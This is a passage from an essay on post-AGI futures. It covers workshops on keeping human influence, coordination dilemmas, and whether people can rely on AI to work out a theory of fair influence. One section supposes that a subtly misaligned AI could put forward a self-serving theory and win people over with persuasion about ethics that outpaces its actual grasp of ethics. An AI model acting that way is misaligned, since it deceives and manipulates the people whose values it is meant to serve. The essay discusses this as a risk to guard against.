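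Global coordination involves a similar conflict. Duvenaud suspects that every stable good outcome needs strong global coordination, but he finds this frightening because a mistake could become permanent. To explain the need for coordination, he compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified city government could decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one house at a time, somebody will always have a reason to take the next bit of land. He expects coordination to get easier as AI improves, while people's influence shrinks. The outcome therefore depends on whether people still have enough influence to shape the agreement when it becomes possible.

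### What the workshops produced

Two talks at the July 2025 workshop contradicted each other. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether this talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Liam Patell replied to MacInnes with a model in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that protects citizens' welfare. The number of competitors therefore matters, and it is unclear whether a world with two leading AI powers and nearly 200 states counts as having two competitors.

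Duvenaud wrote in the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path in which AGI arrives and human interests still count. The best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the workshop would show people that there was no plan or positive vision, but he feared it would make experts look as if they were calmly handling things, a concern the Schwartz Reisman Institute also reported. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

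The second workshop took place in San Diego that December. Its draft programme, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, included a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values we would recognise. Millidge pointed out that many animals share values with people, which suggests that competition can produce some of them again. Duvenaud had said in his interview that he expected sight, memory and communication to survive without help, but not children's laughter, family farms or particular languages. Participants also discussed the cost of a worldwide basic income. Ten dollars a day for everyone would cost about $30 trillion a year, which is roughly a quarter of today's world output but under 3 per cent of an economy ten times as large. One organiser concluded that nobody yet had good answers but that people were starting to agree on useful ways to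 approach the problem.

One question at the third workshop, held in Berkeley in May 2026, was whether different minds might converge on similar ideas of goodness. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, Paul Christiano was scheduled to describe "A typical, reasonably-good future", which is close to what Duvenaud had found missing. The organisers don't seem to have published a summary of the results.

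Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, the announcement of a 2026 workshop in Seoul, lists three positive visions from the heads of leading AI companies. Dario Amodei expects AI to fit a century of biological progress into a decade, Sam Altman expects massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis expects the end of all disease. These visions describe what people would receive, and all three could come true in a society where people had no influence, so they don't answer Duvenaud's complaint that there is no positive vision.

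### Leaving the problem to AI

Douglas guessed in May 2025 that the full theory of agents made of agents would have to wait for aligned early AGI systems. AI has become much better at research since then. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Douglas's guess would look very good if the theory were only a hard piece of mathematics.

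But a famous problem in mathematics usually comes with an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof. Nobody has stated the theorem that would explain the Constitution, and much of the work is finding the right definitions. Tao and the other medallists also argued that solving such problems is only a proxy for understanding. An AI could prove thousands of true theorems about "kindness" under a definition that no one should accept. AI can derive the consequences of each definition, and people can judge whether those consequences match what they mean.

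The guess also requires the AI to be aligned, and progress on alignment has been slower. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". An AI with slightly wrong values might propose a theory of fair influence that suited it, and people couldn't check that theory the way they would check a proof. Kulveit adds that AI may get better at persuading people about ethics faster than it gets better at ethics, so finding its theory convincing would be weak evidence that it was right.

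Waiting for AI to produce the theory is also risky, because people may lose the influence they need to act on it. Suppose they lose 10 per cent of their remaining influence each year and need at least half of today's influence to reform their institutions. They would have less than seven years to do so. If AI took five years to produce the theory and governments took three to act on it, the reforms would come too late. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this approach might work if everyone got a very capable system on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity. But he expects the powerful to get better systems first and to use them mostly for their own ends.

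Douglas thinks trying to find a solution in advance can't hurt, though he also warns that a solution could set off a scramble for power, and would rather this happened while people still had a decent amount of influence. Researchers could prepare without a new theory by writing down a few hundred cases now, some in which an institution changed people's values fairly and some in which it manipulated them, and having people from many countries judge each one. If an AI later proposed a theory, researchers could check it against judgements people had made before AI had much chance to influence them.
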